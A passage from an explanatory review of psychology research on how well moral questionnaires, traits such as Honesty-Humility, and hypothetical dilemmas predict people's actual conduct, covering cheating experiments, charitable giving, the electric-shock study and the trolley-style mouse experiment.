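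Among 51 students who had answered the questionnaire only once, three months before the letter, the obligation rating correlated with volunteering at .47. Among 59 who had answered only once, six months before, the correlation was .13. The difference may overstate the decline over time, because among another 141 students who answered both times, the answers from three months before correlated with volunteering at only .26. Combining the two three-month groups gives about .32, which is a safer estimate than .47 for a well-matched moral question asked three months ahead.

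The attenuation formula helps show that the students really had changed their minds. Their total scores on seven items about helping correlated at .65 over three months, and the scale's reliability was .77 the first time and .82 the second. Dividing .65 by √(.77 × .82) gives a corrected correlation of .82. If random error alone had caused the differences, the result would have been close to 1.

Schwartz then divided the students who had answered twice into groups according to how much their general attitudes toward helping had shifted. The obligation rating correlated with volunteering at .47 among those with stable attitudes and at −.03 among those with unstable ones. These subgroups were fairly small, so neither figure is precise. The stability of the answer about blind pupils made no difference to the correlation. Schwartz thinks this is because people seldom have an existing attitude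 toward something so specific and instead work one out from their general values when asked, so the correlation depends on how stable those values are.

Conner and Norman cite studies in which people acted more dependably on attitudes they regarded as matters of right and wrong. They also cite a study of precautions against COVID-19 that tested eight qualities of attitudes. When the researchers examined each quality separately, six of them, including moral basis, affected how well attitudes predicted behavior. When they examined all eight together, only the attitude's importance to the person and the agreement between feelings and beliefs still had an effect. After they allowed for stability as well, only importance did. Stability also matters for intentions. In another study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions predicted behavior at .60 among people whose intentions were stable and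 at .27 among people whose intentions were less stable.

### A broad questionnaire and one costly act

Suppose a researcher gives people a moral questionnaire and, some weeks later, a single chance to donate part of their pay to strangers. The care items don't mention donating or these strangers, so compatibility is low. The researcher observes only one act, so the effects of whatever else was on people's minds that day don't average out. Donating is a form of helping that costs people money.

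In a rough calculation, if care scores had a true correlation of .50 with a general tendency to help, using a single act with a reliability of .30 would lower the observed correlation to about .25. If difficulty and pressure then reduced it in the same proportion as in the 2005 meta-analysis, where it fell from .41 to .30, it would drop to about .18. With a true correlation of .30, the result would be .11. These figures are only illustrative because the causes overlap, and acts that require sacrifice may be more or less reliable than assumed here. Still, a weak correlation with one such act is compatible with a much stronger link between people's values and their general behavior.

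Small studies can easily miss a correlation of this size. A researcher needs about 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .18 at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 50 or 100 participants, the result will most likely not be significant, even if the link is real.

The researcher could improve the question, as Schwartz did, by describing the request in advance and asking people how obliged they would feel to agree. The researcher could also offer the same people ten chances to donate over a year and add up what they give. Repeated chances are much harder to arrange when the act is harmful or requires a real sacrifice, so experiments on such acts often observe each person only once.

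## How well do moral questionnaires predict moral conduct?

The correlation between a broad moral questionnaire and one act that requires a sacrifice was .11 to .18 in the rough calculation above. When researchers have compared such questionnaires with behavior they observed themselves, most correlations have been between about .15 and .25. These may be slightly higher because the acts usually took only a few minutes or a few euros. Apart from trolley dilemmas, researchers have mainly tested four kinds of instrument, which measure moral values, moral identity, moral traits and moral reasoning.

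### Moral values

Few studies have tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire against what people do. Researchers commonly combine its five scores into two: an "individualizing" score for care and fairness, which protect individuals, and a "binding" score for loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together.

*On the Determinants of Other-Regarding Behavior* (2015) called it uncertain whether the questionnaire predicts how people treat others. Burr, O'Grady and colleagues (2019), in *On the determinants of other-regarding behavior*, tested this outside the laboratory by checking whether people did the small favor of returning a follow-up survey. People with higher individualizing scores were more likely to return it, while those with higher binding scores, especially on authority, were less likely to.

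*The congruency between moral foundations and intentions to donate*, a 2016 Swedish study, compared questionnaire scores with what 1,008 people said about their charitable giving and with actual donations in two experiments. People with higher individualizing scores gave more in both the self-reports and the experiments. People with high binding scores reported giving more to medical research, which is likely to benefit their own group, but they gave less in the experiments, even when the appeal was for medical care in their own country. The experiments had 126 and 200 participants, so they could reliably detect only correlations of at least about .25 and .20, respectively.

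The same group later ran a larger test with 985 Swedish adults. After a survey that took most people at least ten minutes, the researchers asked participants whether they would answer "a few extra questions" for charity. Each person who agreed chose a charity, and the researchers gave it 5 kronor, about 50 US cents. About 59% agreed. Agreeing correlated at .20 with individualizing scores and at −.18 with binding scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .20 means that about 67% of people with above-average individualizing scores agreed, compared with 51% of the rest.

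The scores also helped predict which charity people chose. Among the 584 who agreed, those with higher binding scores more often picked a charity that works in Sweden (r = .20) and less often one that works abroad (r = −.19). But once the researchers accounted for people's age, sex, education, politics and religion, the moral scores explained only another 1.1% of the variance in how much people said they had given that year.

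*Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) reports one of the most recent tests, with 1,542 Americans recruited online. One player, the proposer, offered a second player a share of 10 cents, and the second player set the lowest offer they would accept. In the ultimatum game, both players got nothing if the offer was too low. In the impunity game, the proposer still kept the rest of the money and never learned of the rejection. Only the ultimatum game therefore gives a selfish proposer a reason to make a decent offer.

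Moral Foundations scores predicted offers in the impunity game but not in the ultimatum game. Each additional point on the 0-to-5 scale was associated with an offer 0.45 cents higher in the impunity game and 0.02 cents higher in the ultimatum game. If scores varied about as much as in the larger Swedish study, the 0.45-cent difference would correspond to a correlation of about .17. The small variation in ultimatum game offers may have contributed to the null result, since 84% of proposers offered exactly half, compared with 61% in the impunity game.

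Participants filled in the questionnaire after playing, so their scores were not strictly forecasts, and some people may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. But Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara ran a second experiment in which they told some players to do what they thought was morally right. This raised the average offer in the impunity game from 4.32 to 4.92 cents. The average ultimatum offer rose from 4.79 to 4.95 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. So people's moral views seem to influence their offers when self-interest gives them no reason to be generous.

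Everyday moral acts are harder to record. *Pure Prosociality?* (2026) related moral foundations to people's stated intentions to give coins or time over ten days, with a follow-up a year later, but did not measure actual giving.

### Moral identity

Moral identity is how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. The most common questionnaire lists nine qualities, including caring, fair, honest and hardworking. Respondents picture someone with these qualities, then rate how much they agree with statements such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics."

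Psychologists disagreed about whether moral identity should predict moral behavior. Some considered it the best available predictor. Others argued that people mostly want to look moral without making the sacrifices that morality requires, so identity and conduct would be unrelated. Research on "moral licensing" suggested that the link could sometimes be negative, because people who feel confident of their own goodness may allow themselves a lapse.

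Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22. The average was almost the same for helping (.22), refraining from harm (.22) and ethical conduct at work or in a profession (.24). It depended somewhat more on how researchers had measured the behavior:

| Measure of behavior | Average correlation |
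| --- | --- |
| The person's own report of past behavior | .25 |
| Someone else's report | .25 |
| The person's stated intentions | .19 |
| Direct observation | .17 |

These differences were only marginally significant. Other people's reports correlated with moral identity just as strongly as self-reports, so flattering self-descriptions don't seem to explain the higher figures. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that aggregation partly explains them. A colleague's report draws on many occasions over a long time, while an experimenter usually sees only one.

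The relevant correlation for forecasting a single observed act is .17, barely higher than the average of .15 that Wicker found for attitudes in general. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity "fares no better" than other psychological predictors. For comparison, they cite an average of .18 for the emotions that children and adolescents expect to feel after doing right or wrong.

### Honesty-Humility and cheating

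Honesty-Humility is one of six broad traits in the HEXACO personality model. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Some of its items are blunt, such as one on whether respondents would steal a million dollars if they were certain to get away with it.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies, with 5,002 responses in all, that had compared this scale with cheating for real money. In a typical study, participants tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and said whether they had got the result that paid, usually €5. Researchers couldn't tell whether any one person was lying. They could estimate how many people were, because they knew how often the winning result should occur. If d is the share of people prepared to lie and p is the chance of an honest win, then:

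share who claim the prize = d + (1 − d) × p

In one of the studies, the chance of winning was 25%, but 50% of participants claimed the prize. The estimated proportion of people prepared to lie, d, is therefore (.50 − .25)/(1 − .25), or one third. Across all 16 studies, Heck and colleagues estimated this proportion at 26%.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on Honesty-Humility had roughly half the odds of lying (odds ratio 0.53). An estimated 38% of people one standard deviation below the average were prepared to lie, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above it. A rough conversion gives a correlation of about −.27 between the scale and being prepared to lie. With a 25% chance of winning, the correlation between the scale and claiming the prize would be about −.18, because honest winners claim it too. The −.18 is fairer to compare with the correlations for values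 and identity, which nobody has corrected for this kind of luck.

Heck and colleagues examined the scale's four parts separately to test whether it predicts cheating only because it asks about cheating. Modesty, which has no obvious connection with theft, predicted lying about as well (odds ratio 0.64) as fairness did (0.63), and each part still improved the prediction when they entered all four together. These comparisons are tentative because each part had only two or three items. The link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks had passed between the questionnaire and the cheating task, which suggests that it does not depend on participants remembering their answers and behaving consistently with them.

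Other traits were much weaker predictors. Conscientiousness, which many people might expect to matter, had an odds ratio of 0.86, and its effect disappeared once Heck and colleagues took Honesty-Humility into account. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024), a paper on other traits and dishonesty, still names Honesty-Humility as the most notable of the robust predictors.

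Even so, the scale is poor at identifying individual liars. For 92% of participants, the estimated probability of lying was below 50%, so the best guess about nearly everyone was that they would be honest. The estimate was only 54% for someone scoring two standard deviations below the average, which is lower than about 39 in 40 people.

### Honesty-Humility and sharing

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) used 770 studies to compare 51 traits with behavior in economic games, where people decide how much to keep and how much to give to others or to a common fund. Most of the games involved real rewards, though about 16% were hypothetical. More than half of the results had never been published, which reduces the concern that journals publish only positive findings.

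Honesty-Humility correlated with generous or cooperative choices at .17, or .20 after correction for measurement error. That average hides large differences between games:

| Situation | Corrected correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Dividing money with someone who has no say (the dictator game) | .26 |
| Deciding how much to return to someone who trusted the player with money | .22 |
| Making an offer that the other person can reject | .09 |
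| Accepting or rejecting someone else's offer | .02 |

Thielmann and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern. They argue that a trait affects behavior only when the situation lets people act on it. Honesty-Humility is mostly about not exploiting people, so it should matter when someone can take advantage of a powerless partner but make little difference when the partner can retaliate. The results for most traits fit this idea. Of the 33 traits they had linked to some feature of the games, 30 had a correlation with behavior of at least .05 in either direction, compared with only 5 of the other 18.

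Proneness to guilt was a slightly better predictor than Honesty-Humility, at .22 after correction. Empathy reached .12 and self-control .03. The highest figure, .26, was for social value orientation, but researchers usually measure that by asking people to divide hypothetical sums of money, so this is close to using one game to predict another.

The games themselves are imperfect measures of generosity. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of about .70 to .80 when people play the same game twice, and about .40 between different games. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, from 2026, cites lower correlations for repeated play, of .57 to .63 after six weeks and .36 after 124 days. The paper also describes the link between self-reported and observed prosociality as weak and inconsistent. The correction from .17 to .20 is about as large as the questionnaire's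 unreliability alone would require, so it probably leaves out the unreliability of the games. If a game had a reliability of .60, correcting for that as well would raise .20 to about .26.

### Moral reasoning

An older tradition measures how people reason about moral problems more than what they conclude. In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing people about dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. He scored their justifications by stage, from fear of punishment at the bottom to general principles at the top. Later tests replaced the interview with a questionnaire in which respondents rate and rank possible considerations.

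In 1980 Augusto Blasi reviewed roughly 75 studies that compared moral reasoning with conduct, and about three quarters of them found a positive link. He counted supporting studies instead of averaging their correlations, so his review shows that the link usually exists but gives little indication of its strength. The evidence was clearest for delinquency, where young offenders reasoned at lower stages of moral reasoning than other young people, and weaker for honesty and altruism. Blasi found little support for the idea that people at the highest stages are better at resisting social pressure when they have to act.

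A 2006 meta-analysis by Stams and colleagues covered 50 studies of young offenders and found that their moral reasoning was 0.76 standard deviations below that of their peers. With groups of equal size, that would be a correlation of about .35, which is large for the field. But the young people had already offended, so the result doesn't show that moral reasoning predicts later offending. Many were in custody, which may itself affect how they reason. Comparing convicted offenders with everyone else also gives a stronger correlation than a researcher would find in an ordinary school class. Summing up the meta-analyses, Hertz and Krettenauer describe the overall effect of moral judgment as small, explaining no more than 10% of the variance in behavior, or a correlation of at most about .32.

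### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Behavior | How researchers measured it | Size of the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral values: care and fairness | Answering extra questions for charity | Observed | r = .20 (larger Swedish study) |
| Moral values: total score | Offers in the impunity game | Observed | 0.45 of 10 cents per point, r roughly .17 (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara) |
| Moral identity | Helping, not harming, ethical conduct at work | Observed | r = .17 (Hertz and Krettenauer) |
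| Moral identity | The same | All methods | r = .22 (Hertz and Krettenauer) |
| Honesty-Humility | Lying for money | Estimated from claims | Odds ratio 0.53, r roughly −.27, or −.18 before removing luck (Heck and colleagues) |
| Honesty-Humility | Sharing and cooperating in games | Mostly observed, with real rewards | r = .17 (Thielmann and colleagues) |
| Guilt proneness | The same | Mostly observed, with real rewards | r = .20 (Thielmann and colleagues) |
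| Moral reasoning | Delinquency, honesty, helping | Mixed | r up to about .32 (Hertz and Krettenauer) |

The questionnaires differ less in how well they predict behavior than their reputations suggest. Honesty-Humility has by far the best evidence for predicting cheating, but its uncorrected correlations are no higher than the Swedish result for care and fairness. The table can't properly rank the questionnaires because they were tested against different acts. A proper ranking would require giving the same people several questionnaires and then the same chance to act.

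There are still good reasons to expect a narrow trait scale to predict better than a broad value scale when the trait fits the situation. Honesty-Humility items concern what people would do for money or status, so they are more compatible with a cheating task than a rating of how much cruelty matters. A broad score can also combine values that correlate with behavior in opposite directions. In the larger Swedish study, individualizing scores correlated with helping at .20 and binding scores at −.18. If the two scores were unrelated, their sum would correlate with helping at about .01. In the impunity game, the care scale alone had almost as large an effect as the whole questionnaire, even when the analysis included the other four scales.

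A trait doesn't predict prosocial behavior well just because it is narrow, though. Thielmann and colleagues class Honesty-Humility as a broad trait and found that both broad and narrow traits can predict prosocial behavior. Integrity, a narrow trait that sounds ideal for predicting it, had an average corrected correlation of only .08. This was not significantly different from zero, and the results varied widely between studies.

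The evidence on observed behavior is thinnest for moral values. The acts studied include returning a survey, answering a few questions and sharing 10 cents, and none required much sacrifice. For moral identity, only 34 of the 124 results that Hertz and Krettenauer collected came from direct observation. There is more data on Honesty-Humility, but the prizes in those studies were small and much of the work comes from one group of collaborators.

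Most of this research also gave each person only one chance to act, so the quirks of that occasion were not averaged out. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) gave 1,916 people three paid cheating tasks over periods of up to three years, a design that can separate a lasting tendency to cheat from a single lapse. Similar data on moral values would help show whether the low correlations come from the questionnaires or from observing people only once.

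### Does expertise in ethics help?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether people who think about ethics for a living act on their moral views more consistently than others do. In a survey of American professors published in 2014, they compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments.

The ethicists had stricter views on some issues, most clearly on meat. About 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of non-philosophers. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers. The differences in behavior were not statistically significant.

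Ethicists and non-philosophers in the survey differed greatly in their opinions about eating meat, but at most modestly in what they ate. A real gap of 8 percentage points could easily have gone undetected in groups of this size, especially with one dinner per person. The figures also don't prove that any ethicist was a hypocrite, because the 37% who ate meat could all have come from the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it.

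Schwitzgebel and Rust asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy about answering emails from students. More than 80% of each group said that it was morally bad not to answer consistently, and most professors claimed to answer at least 95% of these emails. To observe behavior directly, the researchers then sent professors three emails that looked like queries from students. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and professors outside philosophy 58%, differences that chance could easily produce.

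The email study also compared each professor's answers with their actions. Within each of the three groups, professors' moral view of ignoring student emails did not significantly predict how many they answered. This is striking because the question matched the behavior so closely, but range restriction may be partly responsible, since nearly everyone agreed that ignoring students was wrong. Answers and actions also differed in overall level, at 95% and about 60%. Some messages may have gone to spam folders, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

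Ethicists also voted about as often as other philosophers and professors in other fields, according to official records covering eight years of elections. Only political scientists voted more often, by about 10 to 15%. In a 2009 study, Schwitzgebel checked library catalogs for missing books. Obscure modern ethics books, the kind borrowed mostly by professors and advanced students, were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. Classic ethics books were about twice as likely to be missing. Nobody knows who took the books, so this is much weaker evidence about ethicists than the emails or the votes.

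Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again reported no better behavior on most issues. Meat was an exception this time, as ethicists held stricter views about eating it and reported eating less of it.

Comparisons between professions can't show how studying ethics affects behavior, because people choose their field. Ethicists might have behaved worse if they hadn't studied ethics. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem by running an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes, published in 2020. They assigned some students to a session on the ethics of eating meat and the others to one on charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes.

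The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Opinion and behavior therefore moved in the same direction, and the evidence on behavior did not rely on self-reports.

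The same team found a similar drop in a second study, from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, but they compared students who took the class with similar students who didn't, instead of randomly assigning some to a control session. The effect showed some signs of fading after a few weeks. Half of the students in that study also watched a film with footage from factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. It is unclear whether the arguments changed what students bought, or whether 50 minutes of discussing meat with classmates would have been enough without them.

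## How do people's choices change when the stakes become real?

The professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey answered far fewer student emails than they claimed to. Experiments can measure this kind of gap more exactly by giving some people a real choice and asking others to imagine the same choice. Researchers have found large gaps this way. People are usually less generous than their answers suggest, but in at least one well-known case they were more honest.

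### Money against electric shocks

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave volunteers in Cambridge £20 and told them that another participant was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken it. Spending the full £1 canceled the shock, and spending nothing left it at full strength. At the end, the researchers multiplied the remaining money by a random factor of up to ten, so a volunteer who spent nothing could take home up to £200.

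Volunteers met the other person, felt a mild sample shock, and then watched the person's hand react on what they thought was a live video. The other person was working with the researchers and the videos were recordings, so the choice was real only in that volunteers believed it was. The researchers excluded four volunteers who seriously doubted the setup.

The 20 people who made the choice for real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some money. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do. Only 7% of them said they would keep any money, and the average was £1.53. Of 88 other people who heard about the task in advance, 74% wrongly expected participants to do less harm when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

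Part of the difference probably comes from the wording of the written question, which asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The reported average and spread are what you would get if 24 people gave up everything and two kept everything. In the real task, people made 20 small decisions on a sliding scale and could compromise by paying, say, 40p each time, which the written question didn't obviously allow.

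FeldmanHall's team then tried three more detailed imaginary versions on new participants. In one, 63 people read a longer description, and in another, 18 people made all 20 decisions on a computer. In the most lifelike version, 15 people also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed, and in the most lifelike one they kept about as much as people did when the stakes were real. With groups of 15 and 20, the study could easily have missed a difference of £3, but the gap between the short description and real conduct was £11.

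The description with the least detail predicted what people did least accurately. The gap between what people said they would do and what they did closed before any real money or pain was involved.

### Forecasting one's own generosity and honesty

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people to predict their own good deeds. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83% of students said they would buy at least one daffodil, and they predicted that 56% of their fellow students would. When the sale took place, 43% did. In another experiment, people imagined being able to donate some of the $5 they had earned for taking part. They predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that others would give $1.83. People who actually had the choice gave $1.53.

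Dunning argues in The Psychologist that people generally forecast their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. But forecasts about other people can also be badly wrong, as in the survey about electric shocks.

Economists call the overstatement of payments "hypothetical bias". They often encounter it when they ask what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 28 studies, which contained 83 comparisons. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, meaning that in a typical comparison people said they would pay 35% more than they did. Some ratios were far larger and pulled the mean up to about 2.6. The ratio was 1.6 in Epley and Dunning's donation experiment and about 2.5 in the shock experiment, where people said they would spend £18.47 to protect the other person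 but spent £7.48.

A study of cheating found the opposite error, with students predicting they would cheat more than others actually did. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students in Toronto 15 tedious arithmetic problems and promised them $5 for getting at least ten right. The experimenter told them that a software glitch would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar, and the students thought nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Other students saw the same problems one at a time and said whether they would look at each answer. They predicted that they would cheat on 4.82 problems on average, but the students who could actually cheat did so on only 0.96.

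Together, the two groups had only 39 students, but a larger pilot study found a gap of about the same size. The students' forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.32, so many must have predicted little or no cheating while others expected to cheat on most of the test.

### Trolley problems in virtual reality

Researchers can't test people with a real runaway trolley, so some use virtual ones. Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, gave the same people four sacrificial dilemmas twice, on average 102 days apart. In one session, participants read the dilemmas and judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate. In the other, they saw the scenes on a large monitor and had ten seconds to press a button. The 34 people in the analysis endorsed the sacrifice in 76% of the written dilemmas and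 made it in 95% of the virtual ones. The difference was clear among people who read the dilemmas first, but smaller and not statistically significant among those who started with the virtual scenes, perhaps because they wanted their later answers to match what they had done.

The gap can be much larger in the footbridge case. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) had people wear a headset and decide whether to use a joystick to push a large man off the bridge. In the first study, of 40 students, 70% of those wearing the headset pushed him. Among those who read the dilemma instead, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In the second study, of 60 members of the public, 63% pushed, compared with 10% who said they would. The joystick probably didn't cause the gap, since people who answered written dilemmas with a joystick gave much the same answers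 as those who used a keyboard. But a voice in the virtual scene suggested pushing the man and added, "If you're going to push him, do it now", which may have made pushing seem more like the expected thing to do.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, found that the share of people who sacrifice one person to save several is usually higher in virtual reality than on paper. The difference varies a lot, and in two of the other footbridge studies it was only about 12 or 13 percentage points. In an early study of the switch version, about 90% of people sacrificed the one, a rate similar to that in ordinary surveys, which left little room for a difference. A comparison of traffic dilemmas also found minimal differences between text and virtual reality.

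People's choices in virtual reality usually shift in the same direction as in a 2018 experiment with mice, where 34% of people who imagined the choice let five mice be shocked instead of one, compared with 16% of those who believed it was real. But participants in virtual reality know that nobody will get hurt and that they won't face a trial, a grieving family or a lasting reputation as a killer if they push the man. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe criticism of how lifelike the scenes were. Patil's participants saw the tracks from above and went through eight scenes in quick succession, which a critic compared to a video game. These studies are better evidence of how a more vivid presentation changes people's choices than of what they would do on a real bridge.

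Virtual scenes can also add practical limits that a written dilemma leaves out. In a driving simulator study in the same review, people had two seconds, in poor visibility, to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Only 43% hit the one. This result probably has more to do with how fast people can see and steer than with their moral views.

### Why answers and actions differ

One explanation is self-presentation. Being generous on paper requires no sacrifice, so people describe the person they would like to be, or would like the researcher to see. That fits the results for the daffodils and the short description of the shocks. It doesn't fit the cheating study, where the forecasters made themselves look worse than the students who took the test. It is also harder to reconcile with the results for the most lifelike imaginary shocks, because those participants could have flattered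 themselves just as easily as the people who read a paragraph. *You can't judge me!* found that virtual observers did not influence people's moral judgments, although a simulated onlooker may not make anyone feel closely watched.

Temptation may well add to the gap between what people say they would do and what they do in some situations, but it can't be the general explanation. FeldmanHall's team first interpreted their result this way, since a real £20 note may be harder to give up than an imaginary one. But people kept just as much when the money was imaginary and the rest of the setup was lifelike. The students in Toronto had real money to gain by cheating and mostly didn't, and nobody gains anything by pushing a virtual man off a bridge.

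The team later attributed the difference to missing detail. People who read a short description have to imagine the rest, and they may fall back on a simple rule such as "don't hurt others". The steady change across the four imaginary versions supports this. But each version changed more than one thing, so the experiment can't show which details mattered. For example, going through 20 separate decisions also made compromise easier, and participants met the other person in the same version that added the sample shock.

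Other results suggest that making a dilemma more realistic is not enough by itself to change people's choices. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a later virtual footbridge experiment in which making the harm from doing nothing easier to see and hear didn't noticeably affect what people chose. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* found no significant correlation between how realistic people considered a dilemma and how they answered it.

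The last explanation is that calm people tend to underestimate how much their emotions will affect them later, which psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap. This could produce errors in either direction, since guilt or nervousness can stop someone from cheating and fear can stop someone from helping. Teper and her co-authors recorded students' bodily reactions and found stronger ones in those who could really cheat than in those who were only forecasting. A measure of how heart rate varies with breathing statistically accounted for part of the difference in cheating. This result is suggestive, but the analysis combined real and forecast cheating, so anything else that differed between the two groups could have contributed. *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, a follow-up by Teper, Tullett and colleagues, examined whether people fail to anticipate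 how they will feel. It again found that people forecast too much cheating.

The virtual reality results don't show a consistent link between emotional reactions and choices. In an early trolley study, people with stronger bodily reactions were less likely to sacrifice one person to save several. Patil and colleagues expected a similar pattern, but their participants sacrificed the one person more often in virtual reality than in text, even though they reacted more strongly to the virtual scenes. In Francis's two studies, people's heart rates rose during the virtual dilemma but did not predict who would push. Emotion can explain all of these results after the fact, but it isn't much use for prediction unless researchers say in advance which emotion a situation will produce and how it will affect people's choices.

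None of the four explanations accounts for all the results. Missing detail has the best experimental support as an explanation for the shock results, and emotion is the most promising explanation for the cheating results, but no single experiment has varied all four factors separately.

### Why a level gap does not settle the question of ranking

The results so far are mostly about averages. FeldmanHall, Teper and Francis each compared one group's answers with another group's choices, so nobody can check whether the people who gave kinder answers also acted more kindly. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of research on moral dilemmas, likewise distinguishes whether people respond similarly to hypothetical and real situations from how well their survey answers predict what they do.

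Knowing how many people say they would push and how many do push leaves uncertainty about how well each person's answer predicts their action. Francis's second study gives an idea of how much. Suppose 100 people answer the footbridge question and later face the virtual bridge, and, at the study's rates, 10 say they would push and 63 push. The table shows the best possible case for the question, in which all 10 who say they would push do so.

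| | Pushes | Does not push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says they would push | 10 | 0 |
| Says they would not | 53 | 37 |

In the best case, the correlation between answer and act is .26. In the worst case, all ten people who said they would push hold back, and the correlation is −.43. The level gap is 53 percentage points in both cases, so we can't infer from it whether the question ranks people fairly well, not at all, or backward.

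The table also shows that a large gap can limit the correlation. Here it can't exceed .26, because 90 people gave the same answer and the question doesn't distinguish between them, which is another case of range restriction. A scale from "certainly not" to "certainly" might do better, since some of those 90 were presumably closer to pushing than others. The written shock question had the same problem because nearly everyone promised to give up all the money.

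Patil and colleagues did test the same people twice. Eighteen of the 34 made the same number of sacrifices both times, and 17 of those had chosen the sacrifice in every dilemma. Of the 16 who changed, 15 moved toward more sacrifices. This is good evidence that the overall number of sacrifices rose, but little evidence about whether people kept their ranking relative to one another, because almost everyone ended up at or near the maximum on the screen.

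Francis and colleagues also gave their participants personality questionnaires before the dilemma. In the first study, people with lower Honesty-Humility scores were more likely to push the virtual man, but this link did not appear in the second study. Both results are weak evidence because only 20 people faced the virtual bridge in the first study and 30 in the second.

A questionnaire can rank people usefully even when there is a large gap between what they say and what they do, as in Dunning's research on student voting. But the gap and poor ranking can also have a common cause. In 2004, Icek Ajzen, Thomas Brown and Franklin Carvajal had 160 students vote on whether to contribute $8 to a scholarship fund, both hypothetically and for real. Students were too generous in the hypothetical vote, partly because they thought more favorably about contributing when no money was at stake. Warning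 students about this bias removed it and made the Theory of Planned Behavior better at predicting who would really pay, presumably because they now thought about the payment as they would if the money were their own.

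## Did trolley judgments predict the choice to shock a mouse?

Patil's team tested the same people twice, but only with virtual victims. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used live mice to make the choice seem real. They found no significant link between students' answers to trolley-style dilemmas and what the same students then did. But the experiment could easily have missed a link of the usual size, so the data don't support the title of the British Psychological Society's article on the study, *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*.

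### Five mice or one

Students at Ghent University in Belgium first answered ten sacrificial dilemmas online. In one, a building is on fire, and pushing a man through a locked window to his death would open an exit for five trapped children. The students rated how appropriate each sacrifice was from 1 to 5. The average of the ten ratings is their battery score, which had good reliability (alpha .86). Bostyn and colleagues interpreted the score as a measure of preference for consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right. The students also rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each sacrifice. A high rating for refusing suggests a preference for deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome.

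One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone. An experimenter said that the student would have to make a real ethical decision, that the experiment was not about obedience, and that anyone could leave and still get full course credit. The laboratory had an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. Then the timer started. When it reached zero, no mouse was shocked.

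Of the 208 students who had answered the dilemmas, 15 didn't come to the laboratory and one left after seeing the cages, so 192 made the choice. Another 83 students from the same pool answered the ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment, and said whether they would press the button.

| | Real choice | Written choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Let the five mice be shocked | 16% | 34% |
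| Odds ratio for pressing the button, per point of battery score | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| p-value | .406 | .030 |

Students left the button alone about half as often in the laboratory as on paper (p = .017). The article does not mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The study became famous for its second result, that the battery significantly predicted the written choice but not the real one. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no link, is below .05. Roughly converted into percentages, the odds ratios imply that among students who imagined the choice, about 52% of those one standard deviation below the average battery score would say they'd press the button, compared with 78% of those one standard deviation above it. For the real choice, the figures are about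 81% and 87%.

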